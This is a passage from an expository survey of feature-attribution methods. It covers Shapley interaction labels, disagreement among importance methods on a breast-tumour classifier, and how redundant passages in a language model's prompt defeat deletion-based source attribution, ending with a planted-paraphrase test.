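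The labels were right in 86% to 88% of cases on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known logic. They were right for 97% to 100% of amplified, reversed and standalone features, 76% of gated features and 74% of redundant ones. A rule that used only the feature's own effect and its pair score got no gated or redundant features right, because it could not tell them apart. Adding the total attribution of the remaining features to the Shapley-based scores raised their overall accuracy to between 84% and 91%, depending on the rule. The scores had therefore lacked the effect of the other features, which existing tools can supply.

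The labels depend on the smallest effect the user considers relevant. When Oh set this threshold at a tenth of the output's standard deviation, labels on the trained models agreed with labels on the true functions 95% of the time. At a hundredth, agreement fell to between 60% and 70%. The label "redundant" describes the model, not the data. When one feature was a near-copy of another, boosted trees mostly used one of them, and the test labelled the other inactive in 72% of cases.

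### Equal scores on real data

Using real data, Oh also checked how often features with similar scores behave differently. The comparison covered random forests on four of the study's eight datasets: medical insurance, wine quality, Californian house prices and bicycle rentals. It included 3,993 pairs of scores that had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. The paired features had different labels in 45% of cases for insurance, 51% for both wine and bicycles, and 57% for house prices.

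Some pairs involved the same feature in two predictions. Alcohol had SHAP scores of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but it acted alone in the first, while the other features strengthened its effect in the second. The percentages cover only the 812 of 3,360 scores for which the feature had a clear effect and a stable label.

For the smokers sampled from the insurance data, smoking by itself raised the predicted charge by about $18,800. Smoking's interaction with their other features added an average of $7,198 for those with a body mass index of 30 or more and subtracted an average of $8,804 for the rest. These averages come from only a few people, and they describe the model's predictions, not the causes of medical costs.

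### Twelve methods on one tumour classifier

Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve importance methods to a problem where nobody knows the right answer. They trained a random forest to distinguish 362 ductal from 99 lobular breast tumours using 300 measurements of gene activity, microRNAs and proteins. The model was moderately accurate. Given a random held-out tumour of each type, it ranked the two correctly 77% of the time.

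MinShap gave all 300 features a score of zero. The classifier worked, so the measurements must contain information. Half of the features had a correlation of at least 0.72 with the most similar other feature, so the zeros probably have the same cause as MinShap's zeros for the noisy proxies.

The other methods differed mainly in how widely they spread the credit, which accounted for 80% of the variation between their normalised scores. Correlation, refit removal and SAGE spread it over many features, which Raskutti and colleagues take as a sign that most features carry some information. For refit removal, the spread may instead come from estimation error. In their own test with redundant pairs, it gave decisive features scores about as small as those of noise inputs, and dividing such scores by their total makes the error look like widely shared importance. Adding noise inputs to the tumour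 data would show whether that happened.

A further 14% of the variation seemed to separate methods that describe the function from methods that look for information the other features don't provide. Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the predicted probability changes sharply with it, while a test for conditional relevance detected none. For one microRNA the pattern was reversed. The two kinds of method would give a biologist different candidates to study next.

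Part of the disagreement has nothing to do with how the methods define importance. The methods that measure predictive loss were applied to boosted trees instead of the random forest, so their scores describe a different model. The forest's output changes in jumps, so its Integrated Gradients scores presumably depend on the step size. Because the features are so correlated, scoring them in groups would be the most useful next step.

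### Passages in a language model's prompt

Language models often answer questions from documents that a search system adds to the prompt. Users want to know which passage an answer came from. The standard approach is single-feature removal, which here means deleting one sentence or passage and measuring how much less probable the answer becomes. Search results often repeat the same fact, so redundancy is a serious problem for this method.

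*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested this on long documents by masking either the passage marked as the source of the answer or every passage that stated the same fact. The two conditions differed by more than 22 percentage points in every comparison, even at the lower end of the margin of error. Masking random lines of the same area had an effect of only 4% to 10%. Masking only the marked source would therefore often make it look as if the model doesn't depend on the fact.

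What a model learned in training can duplicate information in the prompt. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examined whether models had used the passages they cited. Removing one passage separated used from unused sources with scores of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the whole context raised the scores to between 0.62 and 0.75, as expected if other passages had supplied the same information. But even deleting the whole context doesn't remove what the model learned in training. ContextCite, which fits a sparse linear model to random deletions much as LIME does, scored 0.51 on the one model tested.

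Attention sometimes reveals evidence that deletion misses. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, studied classifiers built from language models, which choose from a list of answers instead of writing text. They trained a simple linear model to predict deletion scores from the classifier's attention, then tested it on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the evidence. On 20 of 24 models, its top choice was marked evidence more often than the text with the highest deletion score. The two methods roughly tied when a single sentence or table row could change the prediction. The attention method did better when the document repeated the evidence or the model could answer without it. Presumably it had learned how models attend to decisive text and could detect that pattern even when deleting the text had no effect because a copy remained.

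The answer key lists the text that supports the correct answer, which is what Cheng and colleagues say they want to find, so these results don't show that their method explains the classifier better. The method also finds the right evidence when the classifier answers wrongly. That is useful to someone checking the answer, but it won't help an engineer find the cause of the mistake.

The Shapley value shares credit between copies, and *MaxShapley* (2025) uses it to credit the sources of search answers. A language model splits an answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the weighted sum of its best ratings on each point. If two sources support the same point with ratings of 1 and 0.9, they get 0.55 and 0.45. This handles overlap sensibly, but it assumes that the key points have separate values. When an answer requires combining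 two passages that are useless alone, the method still gives each passage credit for its own point. The ratings also measure how well the sources support the answer, which may differ from how the model used them to produce it.

Such combinations are hard to find because prompts contain so many parts. *SPEX* (2025) uses a Fourier transform to write the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of inputs. It assumes that only a few terms are large and searches for those. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that about 200 terms are often enough for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, even though a few hundred words can form an astronomical number of groups.

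This assumption suits XOR very well, because an XOR of any number of inputs has just one large term besides the constant. Redundancy is harder to handle. If ten passages state the same fact and any one is enough, the output has 1,023 terms besides the constant, each with a size of about 0.001. Randomly deleting half the passages removes all ten copies only once in 1,024 tries on average, so the output looks almost constant and the fact appears not to matter. ContextCite's random deletions have the same weakness. A reader who suspects copies should compare the text of the passages to find them, then delete them together.

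### Do planted results carry over?

If an attribution method fails on a known function, it will fail in the same way on any model that computes that function around the input being explained. For example, if a language model can take a date from either of two passages, removing one passage won't change the answer, however large the model is. Failure rates don't carry over to other models in this way. The rates from the 21 logical datasets, for instance, depend on the mix of gates in those datasets.

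How much each failure matters in practice depends on how common the pattern is. Another reason Schwenke and Atzmueller think XOR is rare is that inputs seldom exclude each other. A dog in a photograph, for instance, doesn't mean there is no cat. This seems plausible for images, though less so for language, but they did not measure it.

Milder interactions seem common. Oh found that interactions made up 42% to 79% of the explained effect across six real datasets and six kinds of model. Those figures probably overstate interactions in tree models, whose stepwise outputs produce small apparent interactions even between features that act independently. In the insurance example, body mass index changed the size of smoking's effect without reversing it, so the interaction was closer to an AND than to an XOR.

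But even if XOR is rare, AND and OR also cause failures. Schwenke and Atzmueller found that many methods missed needed inputs more often when an answer required every input than when any one was enough. Redundancy is also easy to find in ordinary documents. *One Fact, Many Places* reports that in one collection of questions about documents, 24% of the lists of candidate quotations contained both the marked source and another quotation stating the same fact.

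Benchmarks made from natural data can hide this. *One Fact, Many Places* examined a procedure that selects questions by masking one part of a page at a time to find the source of the answer, then discarding ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions without a copy of the fact but only 37% of those with one, so the share of questions with copies fell from 21% to 12%. An attribution method may therefore do better on the benchmark than on the documents it is used on.

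A tester can check whether a planted result applies to a particular model by planting the feature in that model's own inputs. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) does this by adding near-duplicates to retrieved passages and checking whether the credit splits between copies or stays on one. It uses open models such as GPT-2 and Mistral because commercial services often don't provide the attention weights or probabilities that many attribution methods need.

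The test needs no retraining. The tester finds a question whose answer changes when one passage is removed, adds a paraphrase of that passage, and checks that the answer now stays the same when either version is removed but changes when both are. This establishes the correct result for that model and prompt, which is that the answer depends on having at least one of the two passages. The tester should repeat the test with the passages in a different order, since a language model may favour one version because of its position.
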